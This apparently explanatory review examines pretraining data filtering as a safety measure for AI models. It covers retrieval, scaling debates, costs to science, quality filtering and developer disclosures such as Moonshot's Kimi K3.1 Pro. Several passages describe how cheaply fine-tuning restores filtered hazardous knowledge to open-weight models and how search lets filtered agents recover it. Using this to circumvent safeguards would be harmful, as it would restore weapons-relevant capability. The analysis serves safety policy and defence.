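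In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how well retrieved text can substitute for training. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on web text and set aside other text from the same source in a searchable store. For each test question, a search program added the five most relevant passages from the store to the prompt. Text that a model can look up but never trained on is much like text that a filter removed.

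With a retrieval store of only one token per model parameter, the typical gain was 91% of the largest gain observed, measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. In multiple-choice accuracy, larger models trained on more text gained more from retrieval. So the models that would have the most knowledge without a filter may also recover the most through search.

These questions covered general science and common knowledge, and answering them is easier than carrying out a procedure with retrieved instructions. But the stores were random samples of the web, and someone with a particular aim could collect a few hundred relevant papers instead of billions of tokens.

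A filtered model that can only repeat search results adds little risk, because a person could find the same documents without it. But an agent can also translate a foreign paper, combine partial accounts, notice where they disagree and adapt the method to the equipment at hand. These tasks depend on general ability, which filters deliberately leave intact. Access to search tools is therefore a greater concern now that people no longer use models mainly as chatbots.

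### The dispute over scale

Researchers disagree about whether filtering will work as well on frontier models as it has on small ones. Skeptics argue that a better model can fill more gaps from related knowledge, so removing a narrow set of documents changes less. Anthropic's filter for weapons text, for example, lowered accuracy on weapons questions only slightly. A filter broad enough to keep a strong model from learning about weapons might have to remove much of chemistry and biology, and the model could still look the information up.

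Those who are more hopeful note that this is largely a prediction and that the scaling experiments point the other way. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text slowed learning more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in proteins. A 2026 study by Roland and colleagues also reports it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. A disappointing result from one narrow filter may reflect that filter more than filtering in general, since the outcome depends on how the developer finds the documents to remove and what replaces them.

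The two sides are partly measuring different things. The scaling experiments measure the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size. In the protein experiments, that gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered ones improved too. The largest filtered model ranked viral mutations better than the smallest unfiltered one. Safety depends on whether a model knows enough to help with a weapon, and a filtered model can get closer to that point even as it falls further behind its unfiltered counterpart.

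The experiments also used much smaller models than those in dispute. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many as the largest model in *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence so far favours the hopeful side on the narrow question of whether the gap grows, but it does not show whether a filtered model of that size would be ignorant enough.

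### Users and releases that filtering suits

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable text can train the missing subject back in. Maiwald and colleagues did this with the viral proteins they had removed. Restoring even their largest model's ability to predict viral sequences took only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to retrain and needed a larger share of the original training data. In text models, however, Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell as model size increased.

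Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, based on a cost of about $50 for one of the paper's fine-tuning attacks. This somewhat overstates how easily the filter can be reversed, because the attack did not fully restore the lost knowledge. At that price, computing power is still no obstacle at this scale, though Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

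Not every attacker needs that skill. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can fine-tune an open-weight model and share the result with many others. The developer can't recall the original weights. Tse and colleagues consider the largest models harder to misuse because running or modifying them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Those groups are also the most likely to already have the documents that were filtered out.

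Filtering therefore protects best against people who use the model as released and have neither the documents nor the expertise to find and judge them. It suits small or medium-sized open-weight models that run without a search tool, and subjects whose key facts are scarce, distinct from ordinary science and hard to derive. It gives much less protection for a very large open-weight model built to act as a web agent. AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights. Filtering alone is a poor justification for releasing a very large model built for agentic web use.

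A company that keeps its weights private can combine filtering with monitoring, refusals and account bans. If a user gets past those other measures, the filtered model still has less hazardous knowledge to give. Filtering would also limit the damage if someone stole the weights. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

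### The cost to science

Much of the text that would help someone make a weapon also helps people develop vaccines, diagnose disease or secure a computer network, so filtering it out removes useful knowledge too. The damage outside the filtered subject can be small, though. In the protein experiments, filtering barely changed how well models predicted non-viral sequences, and it slightly improved the largest model's predictions of which parts of a folded non-viral protein touch.

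Most of the loss in predicting viral sequences after filtering came from human viruses that are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss among the virus families with enough data to compare. Filtering also lowered the correlation for retrovirus mutations by 0.342, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were affected most because the unfiltered models had predicted them best. A developer who removed all viruses to prevent the design of a dangerous influenza strain could therefore make a model worse for HIV research while barely changing its performance on influenza.

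Cybersecurity knowledge is even harder to divide into safe and hazardous, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter that removes offensive skill also removes some of that help.

Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a way to avoid choosing between a filtered and an unfiltered model. Their method, GRAM, gives a model a removable compartment for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses). When the model trains on text from one category, only the matching compartment changes. The developer could then remove a compartment before release, or keep it for approved scientists, without training a separate model for each version. The results are preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any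 production model and isn't sure it will.

### Quality filters and safety filters

Developers also filter for quality, to remove spam, broken pages and other text that seems to teach a model little. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power it may be best not to filter for quality at all. Their result concerns only quality filtering, so it is not an argument against filtering for other purposes.

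In one experiment, researchers took 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. They trained models of several sizes for many passes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, then measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text, because the discarded pages still contained something to learn.

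Mohri and colleagues found that adding even documents with their words in random order to the training data usually improved larger models that trained for long enough. In a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" still appear close together.

Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and estimate that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, April 2026*, admires the experiments but would have drawn the opposite conclusion. He calculates that such a run would take a few hundred years on 100,000 Nvidia B200 processors, and thinks the true threshold is probably much higher. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* also supports quality filtering at realistic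 amounts of compute, since it found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered corpus could beat one pass over a corpus ten times larger. The results are compatible, because Mohri and colleagues asked what is best when compute is unlimited.

None of these experiments removed a hazardous subject from the training data or measured a model's knowledge of one. Unlike a quality filter, which succeeds if the model gets better, a safety filter has to keep the model from learning something. The finding that large models learn from almost anything is therefore a concern for safety filtering, because it suggests that a strong model could pick up associations from garbled or fragmentary pages that a safety filter would not flag.

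Looser quality filters would also leave more text for safety filters to check, about 48 times as much if a developer stopped using a quality filter that keeps 2.1% of the crawl. Quality filters probably remove some hazardous documents by accident, such as badly formatted forum posts, and a developer who stopped using one would lose that protection too.

### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI made one of the clearest statements about filtering hazardous knowledge in the document that accompanied its open-weight model. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it used filters it already had to remove harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at similar filtering for GPT-4o. She also said the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about training, which she attributed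 to competition and worries about copyright.

Maiwald and colleagues describe the filtering of dual-use information as common in production models, citing reports from Meta and Google among others, but those reports are less specific. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes removing websites with unsafe or adult content and large amounts of personal information. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 mentions reducing unsafe outputs and removing personal and other sensitive data. A developer could take all of these steps without removing any virology papers from the corpus.

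Anthropic has published more detail than most, but the work by Chen and colleagues was an experiment and does not show how Anthropic filters the data for the models it sells.

Developers of specialized biological models tend to state exactly what data they left out. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the open version of the protein model ESM3, which was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Because the exclusions are specific, outside researchers can test them, and one group has already improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

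O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that some developers of general language models reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods. An outsider judging such a filter would want to know how much text it removed, its recall, how the model compares with an unfiltered version, and how much fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published one of those figures, the comparison with an unfiltered version. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training corpus and the practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It lost twice as many points as that version (19 rather than 9.5), but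 still did well on a test of the skill Moonshot wanted to limit.

The modest effect may be partly due to when the filtering took place. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's original corpus, K3.1 Pro would have started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and removing data from the later training could only limit what that training added. Although Moonshot's measures made K3.1 Pro a weaker hacker than it would otherwise have been, it still outperformed its predecessor on the cyber test.
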